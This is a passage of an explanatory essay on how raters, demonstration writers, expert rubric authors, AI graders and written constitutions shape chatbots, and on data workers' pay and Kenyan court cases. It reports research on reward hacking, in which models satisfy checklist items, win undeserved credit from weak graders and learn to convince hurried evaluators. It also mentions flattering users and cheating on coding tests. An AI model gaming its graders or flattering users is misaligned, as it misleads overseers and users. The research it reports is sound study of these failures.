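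The researchers think preference training had little effect because the two answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. A rater who opposes immigration can't express that view by choosing between two neutral answers. Whoever produces the answers therefore limits which of the raters' opinions can enter the data.

To test this, the researchers had a model answer each of 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. They then marked either the supporting or the opposing answers as preferred. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a reward model, produced large shifts, especially toward positions the model already favored. Reinforcement learning still produced almost none, because the penalty kept the model close to its earlier version. A weaker penalty allowed more change. Even raters with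 strong and consistent opinions may therefore have little influence if engineers set the penalty high.

These results suggest that, at least for opinions, the people who write demonstrations matter more than the raters. But people didn't write the demonstrations in these experiments. Alpaca's examples are synthetic, and WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT conversations using GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat produced neutral models because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. If that caution came from OpenAI's policies, a Llama model trained on WildChat reflects OpenAI's judgment, even though OpenAI had no part in making that model.

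Demonstrations also seem to matter greatly in at least one commercial model. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on demonstrations), Google DeepMind researchers trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Gemini's demonstration data. On tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, these models behaved very similarly to the released versions, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning.

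The team had not expected this result and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. The tests did not cover vocabulary or political opinions. Still, people often credit or blame raters for a chatbot's refusals, and in these two models demonstrations could produce much the same behavior without raters.

Models wrote some of the demonstrations used to train Gemini, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*. The researchers found that filtering out examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. They call some traits "hereditary", including negative emotion and confusion about the date.

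A chatbot's habits are harder to trace to its own raters if it was trained on another chatbot's outputs. If raters in 2022 did lead an early chatbot to use certain words more often, a later model trained on its outputs could do the same, and even a complete list of the later model's raters would not include the people responsible.

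## Whether expert scoring criteria and AI graders replace raters' preferences

Developers also complain that raters' preferences taught chatbots to sound good. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge article from late 2025, sets out their argument. A model trained on people's choices easily learns tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point, but is much less likely to learn something as complicated as checking facts against reliable sources. Hiring experts as raters often only made the answers sound more expert.

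Code either runs or fails, so a model can try many solutions and training can reward the ones that work. No such test exists for a legal brief or a consultant's report, so AI companies now pay professionals to write a separate rubric, or checklist, for each prompt. A second model then grades the chatbot's answers against the rubric. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model produces the ratings instead of people.

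The companies that sell rubrics make the same argument, and they profit from it. Brendan Foody, who runs the data vendor Mercor, wants rubrics to be "super granular". *Feeding the machine* reports that one rubric can take ten hours or more to refine and may contain over a dozen criteria. In OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, a question about an unresponsive neighbor has 19 criteria, including advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. People in the industry said that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, and at ten hours each, 20,000 rubrics would take one person about a hundred years of full-time work.

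### Feedback from written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gave the job of judging harm to a model. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful and gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer. The new version called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They trained the model on many such rewrites, much as they would have on demonstrations.

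In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the one that better followed a written principle. These choices replaced the workers' choices about harm in otherwise ordinary RLHF.

AI feedback took the decision about how to answer harmful requests away from the workers. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often avoided controversial questions, and the researchers blamed the crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted an assistant that would refuse and explain why. With AI feedback, they could change a principle instead of collecting new ratings. Workers later preferred the new assistant to the old one, but Anthropic had told them to choose the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, so their preference partly reflects that instruction.

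The workers kept some influence, since their choices had trained the helpful model that criticized and rewrote its own answers. But for judgments of harm, roughly ten principles replaced tens of thousands of ratings. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a larger group of people should redevelop them.

Anthropic's current principles are written as a long essay rather than a list. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* cites a New York Times report that the company spent months consulting religious scholars and philosophers. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, for future versions of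 itself.

Anyone can read the constitution, unlike the reasons behind 160,000 clicks. But Anthropic mostly explains its values there and leaves the application to the model, because it thinks strict rules work badly in situations nobody foresaw. If a user asks whether to lend money to an unreliable brother, a reader of the constitution could rule out a dishonest answer but would struggle to predict which of two honest answers Claude would rank higher. Rubrics are meant to settle such cases one prompt at a time.

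### One task and the people who handle it

Mercor began in 2023 as a staffing agency that used AI to interview software engineers. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers. When the engineers complained about missed pay, Foody decided to work directly with the AI developers instead of through Scale. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that its recruits include doctors, lawyers and social workers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

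For *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do such work for Mercor and its competitors. One, whom he calls Katya, had been a freelance journalist. After an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin, she joined a project on which hundreds of people invented requests for a chatbot and wrote, for each one, the ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

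Other workers write out every step that led to the ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Some clients only want rubrics for "stumpers", which are prompts their model fails at. A linguist who had written rubrics for a year noticed in late 2025 that questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages no longer stumped the model. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but now struggled to finish one, and then the project ended.

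No public account follows a single commercial task from the order to the finished chatbot, so the table combines steps from Dzieza's interviews and research papers on training with rubrics.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Client | Which subjects it needs, and whether the prompts must defeat its model |
| Vendor | Who qualifies, what the instructions say and how long a task should take |
| Professional | The prompt, the ideal answer and the criteria |
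| Reviewer | Whether the rubric is good enough to deliver |
| Grading model | Whether each new answer meets each criterion |
| Client's engineers | How the criteria add up to a score, and how strongly training follows it |

A professional who writes scoring criteria has much more room to use her judgment than a rater who picks one of two answers. Each criterion also has more influence than a single rating among tens of thousands, because it applies to every answer the model writes to a given prompt during training. A mistake in the criterion therefore affects how all those answers are scored.

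How freely a professional can use her own judgment when writing scoring criteria depends on her supervisors. Chris, a writer for reality television, told Dzieza that workers who asked for guidance on Slack might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment", and that people who used their judgment wrongly got fired. The client on the Venezuelan platform similarly valued individual opinions but banned people for low-quality ones. A professional in this position may write down either what she believes makes a good answer or what she thinks the reviewer will pass.

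### A rubric for a family loan

In one version of the example, the brother who wants to borrow money has not repaid earlier loans. Answers A and B both warn that the money may not come back. Answer A also calls him irresponsible and suggests putting a repayment plan in writing, while Answer B suggests asking what the money is for and says nothing bad about him.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to turn a rubric into a reward:

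score = (weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

In this invented example, a financial planner and a family counselor have agreed on the same four criteria but weight them differently.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Planner's weight | Counselor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the money may not come back | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests a written repayment plan | Yes | No | 4 | 1 |
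| Suggests asking what the money is for | No | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Fault: insults the brother | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| **Score of answer A** | | | **0.7** | **0.4** |
| **Score of answer B** | | | **0.6** | **0.9** |

The planner and the counselor notice the same features in both answers and agree on which are good. But they disagree about how much a written plan matters compared with a conversation, so they prefer different answers. Using the planner's rubric as a reward would push a chatbot toward recommending contracts between relatives, while using the counselor's would push it toward recommending that they talk.

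Leaving a criterion out is also a value judgment. If the planner had not thought of penalizing insults, answer A's lead would have grown from 0.1 to almost 0.4. Equal weights aren't neutral either, since with them B would win by 0.75 to 0.5. In a starker example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), equal weights score a wrong answer about the capital of France above the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

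Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, raised a more general objection in *Feeding the machine*. She said reinforcement learning needs a single measure of success and does badly when several conflicting values have to coexist. The planner and the counselor could each be right about different families. If their weights were averaged, B would win by 0.75 to 0.55, which overrules the planner much as averaging ratings overrules a minority of raters.

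Neither set of weights would penalize false claims, because no criterion covers accuracy. An answer that had all three good features, spared the brother and falsely claimed that courts never enforce an unwritten loan would score a perfect 1.0.

### What models learn from checklists

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI found something similar when they trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own computer-generated rubric. They then had three of the strongest models of the time compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

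Training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The researchers suspect that the makeup of the rubrics caused this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but can hardly list every way it might mislead. HealthBench's human-written rubrics showed the same tendency to a lesser degree, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include.

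When a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, the model being trained increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Early in training, all three judges rejected 39% of the credit it had newly gained on medical questions, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader had typically accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic.

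The developers' complaint about raters therefore applies to rubrics as well. A model can learn merely to satisfy the items on a checklist, just as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to convince hurried evaluators. However, no person judged the overall quality of the answers in the Scale AI study, and a professional who spends ten hours on a rubric may catch faults that a generated one misses. The study is evidence that checklists can fail in this way, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics written at Mercor do.

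*Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated rubrics with about seven criteria for each prompt. In training, the model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but it still failed some of those for content and facts. People do not do the grading because it would cost far more. Over 50 rounds of training, the model wrote about 12,800 answers, and the AI grader cost roughly $12 in total. Paying a person $15 an hour to spend five minutes on each answer would have cost $16,000.

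Rubrics may also favor qualities that reviewers easily agree on. For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by AI models and six by students. The AI essays had higher totals because they earned more points for form and organization. The students' essays came first or tied for first in creativity and natural phrasing, and the readers agreed only weakly on those criteria. Thirty essays are limited evidence, but a company that drops the criteria on which its reviewers disagree may be dropping the ones where people still write better than models.

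### Doctors with the same checklist

Written criteria should make experts more consistent than raters who follow their own taste, but experts still disagree about whether an answer meets the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. The doctors were split in 22.5% of the cases.

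After allowing for chance, the doctors with a checklist were probably less consistent than the contractors who labeled answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Two doctors who judged the same case agreed about 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the contractors. But the doctors passed 77% of the answers, and two people who each pass 77% at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. The tasks also differed, since the doctors marked one criterion and the contractors ranked whole answers.

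Some doctors were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the case. The doctors disagreed more often when the user had left out information or been unclear, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Because only two doctors marked most cases, nobody can tell how much of the remaining variation comes from reasoned disagreement and how much from carelessness.

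The criteria in this dataset were broad, and AI models classified about 70% of them as calling for a value judgment. Doctors would presumably agree more often on a narrow criterion, such as whether an answer mentions a defibrillator. That is an argument for Foody's granular rubrics, but they move the disagreement to the writing of the rubric, when a single author decides that the defibrillator belongs on the list and perhaps that reassuring the caller does not.

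OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. Companies can reasonably take this as a sign that a model is good enough to do the grading, but it doesn't mean the model was right where the doctors disagreed.

### Pay and monitoring at Mercor

Many of these professionals work under conditions similar to those of Google's raters. Software called Insightful recorded Chris's working time to the second, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. To meet his targets, he switched it off while he read instructions, which he did unpaid. Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI.

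Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza spoke to said that projects became more demanding over time while deadlines got shorter and pay fell. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, earned $21 an hour on a project where she and about 5,000 others tagged Instagram videos for Meta. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and invited them to a new one, Nova, which was the same job for $16 an hour.

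Nova was ordinary labeling, so its pay is a poor guide to what a lawyer earns for writing rubrics. Longreads, recommending Dzieza's feature, calls the work low-paying, precarious and exploitative. This fits most of his interviews, but he also met a playwright who made $10,000 a month. Katya had fun with her first project and said it was "like having a real job", but it stopped two days after she started. Futurism, quoting a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that Katie Williams, a video editor, had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months and joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job someday.

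Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the company offers contract work, which can grow, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. In her view, many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Several workers are suing over whether they are really contractors. Some of the instability starts with the clients. An AI company might order chemistry data, stop the work while it tests the effect on its model, and come back with different instructions. If the new tasks take longer, the price the vendor quoted is too low, so it cuts workers' pay or the time they are allowed.

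Nobody has published a test of how haste affects the rubrics. Haste would probably worsen the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, since listing facts is quicker than imagining how an answer could go wrong.

### Chatbots that do the workers' job

Some workers use chatbots to meet shorter time limits. A retail expert on a stumper project had eight hours per task at first, then five, then three and a half. She turned off Insightful, pasted her prompt into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and had it make the text sound more human.

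Vendors strictly forbid using ChatGPT this way, because they sell verified human expertise. In her case it may have done little damage, since a prompt that the model fails on is useful no matter who wrote it. But if she had also let ChatGPT write the scoring criteria, the client would have paid a retail expert's rate for ChatGPT's criteria for a good dashboard, then trained its own model to meet them.

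No one knows how common this is among professionals. The best-known measurement is from 2023 and covers a different kind of work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Chatbots were already good at summarizing, and no surveillance software monitored those workers, so the rate among professionals may be lower. But the chatbots of 2026 can help with far more of a professional's task.

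Companies also replace raters with models on purpose. WIRED reported in 2025 that GlobalLogic's raters were helping to train a system that would rate Gemini's answers automatically. Google says its raters' scores do not directly affect its models, but an automatic rater could apply what it learned from those raters to millions of answers. If haste had biased the raters toward tidy formatting, the system could learn the same bias.

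### Who has the discretion now

A rubric with explicit weights determines how to compare two answers when each is better on some criteria. Without weights, the grading model has to decide. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six openly available models a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. They told the models to declare no winner if each answer was better on at least one. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts.

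When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the models stuck to the same answer in 577 cases. Every time, that answer was ahead on more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden counting. In the family loan example, counting would favor answer B even if the planner, the counselor and the client had all meant something else.

Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule (2 times in 9,720). But they had been given the results for each criterion. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to read the answers itself and the rubric did not rank the criteria, in 29.8% of 400 conflicts it chose a winner without saying which criterion it had treated as more important. A client could prevent much of this by specifying each criterion's weight.

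Specifying when an answer meets a criterion is harder. Pan and colleagues examined this with human scores from MultiPref, using only pairs in which one answer scored at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on one. The higher-scoring answer contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when they used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when they used the average of the other raters' scores. Raters' overall choices thus almost always agreed with their own scores, but different raters scored the same answers differently. The result depends heavily on who does the scoring, and with rubrics the scorer is usually a model.

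The professionals' share of the work may also shrink. Rubrics written by people were scarce, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models propose criteria and then merges their lists. Under the first method, an expert might contribute only the reference answer, and a model would write the criteria based on it.

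By 2026, professionals had gained real influence over what counts as good work in their own trades, where clients have no judgment of their own to impose. Companies had taken over decisions about refusals, politics and the assistant's character, which Anthropic, for one, had largely left to its crowd workers in early 2022. Grading models determine the outcome in borderline cases, at a scale no workforce could match. Their influence is harder to see than that of the professionals or the companies, because a model's tendency to count criteria isn't written in any rubric or constitution.

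AI companies still use human raters. Surge's Edwin Chen says the companies continue to buy the older kinds of data and that the new kinds complement them, and Anthropic confirmed in September 2026 that people still choose between its models' outputs. Rubrics suit tasks where an expert can say in advance what a good answer contains. Few people can do that for a joke or a letter of condolence, so chatbots may still learn taste in such things from people who click on the answer they like better.

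## Who should decide, and what data workers are owed

Who should shape a chatbot and what companies owe their data workers are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A company could pay its raters well and still train its chatbot to repeat the owner's politics. Another could let a cross-section of the public choose the chatbot's values, then pay the workers who apply them $1.40 an hour.

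### Three roles for a rater

Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argued at a conference in June 2026 that whether a developer has any reason to defer to a rater when they disagree about an answer depends on what the raters are there to do, which developers rarely make clear.

In his extension model, raters judge on behalf of designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves. If the designers think a rater is wrong, they can overrule her. In the evidence model, raters supply information the designers lack, about a fact, such as a safe dose, or about what a community believes. It would be irrational for the designers to ignore it. In the authority model, raters have some right to decide because they represent the public, and their decision counts even when the designers think it's wrong.

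Suppose a user asks what a line in a rap song means, and the chatbot's explanation quotes a slur from the line. Is the answer harmful? The table shows how Coyne's recommendations apply to this case.

| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Does this fit company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers | One verdict, usually the majority's |
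| Give evidence about a fact | People who know about the slur and its effects | From what you know, would this harm anyone? | See whether raters agree with each other | Usually one verdict |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since the public may be divided | The percentage who say yes |
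| Decide for the public | A random, representative group | As a representative of the public, do you think the chatbot should be able to write this? | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | Often a majority vote, if that is fair to minorities |

Suppose seven of ten raters call the answer harmful. Under the extension model, a developer can treat the raters who disagree with its designers as mistaken, even if they are the majority. A developer measuring public opinion should keep the 70% as it is, because the split is what it is trying to measure. Under the authority model, a majority vote might decide. But people the slur doesn't target could then outvote those it does on every question like this, so Coyne thinks the minority's votes may need extra weight.

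On factual questions, adding raters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of 11 raters is right about 92% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 study as evidence, but he thinks many instructions leave raters unsure of their role. A labeler told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own standards or her community's. Three labelers could then give three different answers about the rap lyric only because each understood the question differently. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why agreement rates are often low, though he has not tested it.

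### Responsibility that developers keep

The evidence and authority roles can be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because jurors are likely to find the truth and because the court chose them at random. Extension can't be combined with authority, because raters can only represent the public if they are independent of the designers.

Suppose a company considers the rap answer acceptable and 60% of the public does not. The company recruits 100 people at random, tests them on similar cases and drops everyone who disagrees with it. About 40 people remain, and almost all of them approve the answer. Their approval doesn't show what the public thinks, but the company can now claim that a group recruited from the public supports its policy.

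Coyne calls this risk "responsibility laundering". A developer advertises that experts or representatives made the decisions, but the developer selects these people, corrects them with worked examples and overrules them when they deviate. If the chatbot then harms someone, part of the blame seems to fall on the raters, although the developer kept most of the control. The extension model at least makes clear who is responsible. OpenAI's researchers were direct about this in 2022, when they wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences.

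Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities and using the model that suits each one. He would let companies decide a chatbot's style, since it's their product and reputation. He thinks knowledgeable raters should judge facts, and ratings of offensiveness should reflect community standards. On politically controversial subjects, he thinks developers should seek binding input from the public.

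Current practice matches this fairly well for facts, where companies hire doctors and lawyers to write rubrics. Elsewhere, it is nearly the opposite. Companies write the rules on politics, while raters' personal taste shows most clearly in formatting choices such as bullet points, where Coyne thinks raters have the least claim to decide.

In his own political example, Coyne thinks the public should have authority over whether a chatbot says who won the 2020 US election or refuses to answer, even though the question has a correct answer. A representative group could vote for refusal, which would leave users who wanted to know worse informed. Coyne would reply that whether to refuse is a different question from who won, but someone who thinks users are entitled to true answers won't accept that a majority can withhold them.

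Collective Constitutional AI, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described in 2024, is an attempt to give the public this kind of authority. As Coyne describes it, an outside group, rather than the developer, chooses the principles in the constitution. The group represents the public or has some other claim to legitimacy. The model then applies the group's principles to individual answers.

This is much more practical than asking the public to rate hundreds of thousands of outputs. But a group might easily agree that a chatbot should not demean people and still disagree about whether quoting a slur to explain a song demeans anyone. The model's answer would then depend on what it had learned from its training text. The developer also still decides whether to use the principles in its product, and if it can drop the ones it dislikes, the public has only given advice.

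### What data workers have asked for

The Sama workers who labeled texts for OpenAI had little influence on ChatGPT's values, but they still have a claim to fair pay and proper care because of the work they did and the harm they say it caused them.

Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay, mental health care, benefits and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements, according to 404 Media. Its founding president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute that data workers had nobody to complain to, even after a month without pay. She also wants paid holidays, money for hospital bills and a ban on closing accounts arbitrarily.

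Kinyua thinks naming companies has worked where laws have not, because companies don't want bad publicity for their products. She wants workers to say so if their work is for Meta or ChatGPT. Sama's record gives her view some support, since the company raised base pay and lengthened contracts after Muldoon and colleagues presented their findings. But those gains may not have lasted. Fairwork gave Sama five out of ten in December 2023, while a later French-language article, PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, gives Sama's score as three.

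Kinyua wants to know who the client is and what she is helping to build, so that she can discuss it with the client and perhaps give better feedback. She mentioned a colleague at the organization Tech for Animals who learns what its AI is for and takes part in decisions. Few of the workers' other demands concern what goes into the chatbot.

Some of Sama's former Facebook moderators have joined the African Content Moderators Union, which workers formed after several rounds of layoffs. Four former workers from the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023. That October, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who wanted the companies to take responsibility for the harm the work does to the people who do it.

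In the United States, GlobalLogic raters who tried to organize faced the problem that Google ordered their work but GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed them. Google has said those employers are responsible for the raters' working conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to respect workers' right to bargain and not use confidentiality agreements to silence them.

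Several Mercor workers are suing over whether they are independent contractors or employees. Companies can't normally tell a contractor when and how to work, and Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports that the workers accuse Mercor of doing this. The distinction matters because US law generally gives employees, but not contractors, overtime pay and a protected right to form a union.

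The suits could also affect the data. A client that wants raters to apply its judgment needs someone to train, monitor and correct them, but the more a vendor does this, the more its contractors look like employees. A vendor could lower its legal risk by supervising workers less, but they might then rely on their own judgment more than the client wanted.

### The Kenyan court cases and the outsourcing bill

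The best-known lawsuits are about Facebook moderation, not chatbots. They matter to data workers who train chatbots because they test whether outsourced workers can sue the client as well as the vendor.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He says Sama fired him for trying to form a union. In March 2023 a group of dismissed moderators, about 185 by most counts, sued too. According to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, they say they were also blacklisted from the same jobs at Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. Settlement talks with Meta collapsed in October 2023.

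Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not employ the moderators directly. The Court of Appeal rejected this on September 20, 2024, allowing the workers to continue their case. But it also overturned an order that had suspended the dismissals and required the companies to keep paying the moderators until the case ended.

In February 2026 the judge postponed rulings in both of the moderators' cases, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, a procedural step that allAfrica called a ruling in the moderators' favor. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reported that the larger case was back in court on October 19 and that its claims, which include human trafficking and union-busting,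 remained undecided.

Meanwhile, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill appeared in November 2024, less than two months after the appeal ruling. Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that in December President William Ruto said Sama had approached him about its legal troubles. He announced that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take the company to court again, although the bill was still before parliament.

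The bill's original text, quoted in TechCabal's *Kenya's new law to hold BPO firms liable for employee claims* (2024), made an outsourcing company responsible for any claim an employee raises under the employment contract, and barred the company from arguing in its defense that someone else had benefited from the work. This would help workers whose employer blames its client, but it could also let the client blame the employer. Kinyua understands the bill to mean that workers can sue only the outsourcing company. The quoted sentence does not bar them from suing the client, so the effect may depend on how courts interpret the final version.

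Business groups wanted the outsourcing company to keep most of the responsibility, while tech workers wanted companies that control or benefit from the work to share it. National Assembly majority leader Kimani Ichung'wah defended another clause, which recognizes remote and outsourced workers as employees, according to allAfrica. In July 2026 Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called the legislation "a good bill" but said it neglected people at outsourcing firms, as The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reported.

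The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, and 35 other petitioners had asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had passed it without proper consultation. In June the court refused to rule on a bill that was not yet law, according to Radio Generation's *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*. The National Assembly passed the bill on August 19, and it was awaiting Ruto's signature in late September. allAfrica reported that he signed six bills on November 26, but this one was not among them. That month, the Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter outsourcing rules, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

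A less famous bill might help more people by shortening the time Kenyan employees must work before they can challenge an unfair dismissal. They now need 13 months in the job, which excludes anyone on the one- and three-month contracts that Sama's workers described in 2023, unless the company keeps renewing them. Pulse Kenya's *MPs weigh bill to slash unfair dismissal wait time* describes a proposal from October 2026 to reduce the wait to six months and remove it for people who say they lost their jobs over union activity. The six-month rule would still exclude many workers on short contracts, but a data worker who tried to organize colleagues would be protected from the first day.

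### The case for the companies

Many workers would be worse off without these jobs. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), and the earlier randomized trial found that Sama's training and jobs raised earnings. Venezuelans on the labeling platforms earned many times their country's minimum wage. Many people also like working from home at hours they choose. The AWU-CWA and TechEquity report, though highly critical of the industry, has a section on how workers value flexible and accessible work.

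Professionals can earn much more. Mercor has advertised work for writing experts at $75 to $150 an hour and reportedly pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor says roughly 30,000 people work on its platform each week, so the average is about $470 a week per person. This is close to the $435 a week implied by the median hours and wages in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, though some of Mercor's contractors may work only a few hours. The advertised rates are a poor guide to what most of them earn.

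Complaints can also lead to job losses. In February 2026, Swedish media reported that Kenyan annotators were seeing private footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta then ended a major contract with Sama, which announced in April that it would lay off 1,108 people. Sama's managers did not publicly connect the two events, but a worker told PressAfrik that some colleagues blamed the people who had spoken to reporters. A lawyer told TechCabal that strict liability rules might also deter foreign clients. Sama and Majorel together had employed more than 3,000 Kenyans.

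These are serious arguments, and someone in Nairobi with no other job offer has more reason to care about them than a reader abroad does. But a job can be better than the alternatives and still pay less than the employer could easily afford. At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI's contracts with Sama would have bought 12,000 to 16,000 hours of work. Doubling the labelers' take-home pay of about $1.40 an hour would have cost roughly $17,000 to $22,000 for the whole project, before tax. That is very unlikely to have made OpenAI give up on a filter for ChatGPT.

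Sama's comparison with the minimum wage also depends on which minimum it uses. The agents on the OpenAI project took home less than the legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi.

A vendor that raises its prices alone may lose a contract, but that risk is smaller when a rule covers every vendor. A national rule could still push work to another country, so workers would be safest if clients set minimum conditions for every vendor they use. Meta says it already requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard. That standard may be low, and the requirement didn't protect Sama's staff from layoffs when Meta left. The Oversight Lab said Sama gave notice on April 16 and told people to be out of the building by April 22, according to HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta & Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026).

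### Would better conditions change the chatbot?

More time would probably make ratings more accurate without changing the balance between the client's judgment and the rater's. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, and the guidelines settle 80 of them and leave 20 to her. She is so rushed that she just picks the longer answer in 30% of each group. Her ratings then reflect the client's judgment in 56 pairs, her own in 14 and the shortcut in 30. If more time lets her reduce the shortcut to 10% of each group, the numbers become 72, 18 and 10. The client's share is still four times hers, because the guidelines settle four times as many pairs as they leave to her.

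Job security might change the ratio. A rater who could lose her account over a few mismatches has good reason to guess what a reviewer would say in the 20 open cases. Gonzalo, the Venezuelan who thought a call to kick Latinos out was hateful, expected the client to disagree and mark him wrong. If he could have recorded his view without risking his score, the client might have learned something new, and would have had to notice the disagreement before it could overrule him.

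Higher pay could also attract different people. Since raters' backgrounds explained so little in the PluriHarms data, the change would probably matter more for expertise than for values. For example, a vendor that paid enough to keep doctors would get better ratings of medical answers.

In Coyne's terms, good working conditions can make raters more faithful to the designers or better sources of evidence. They can't give raters authority, because well-paid workers are no more representative of the public than badly paid ones. To give raters authority, a developer would need to recruit them at random and agree in advance to accept decisions it disliked.
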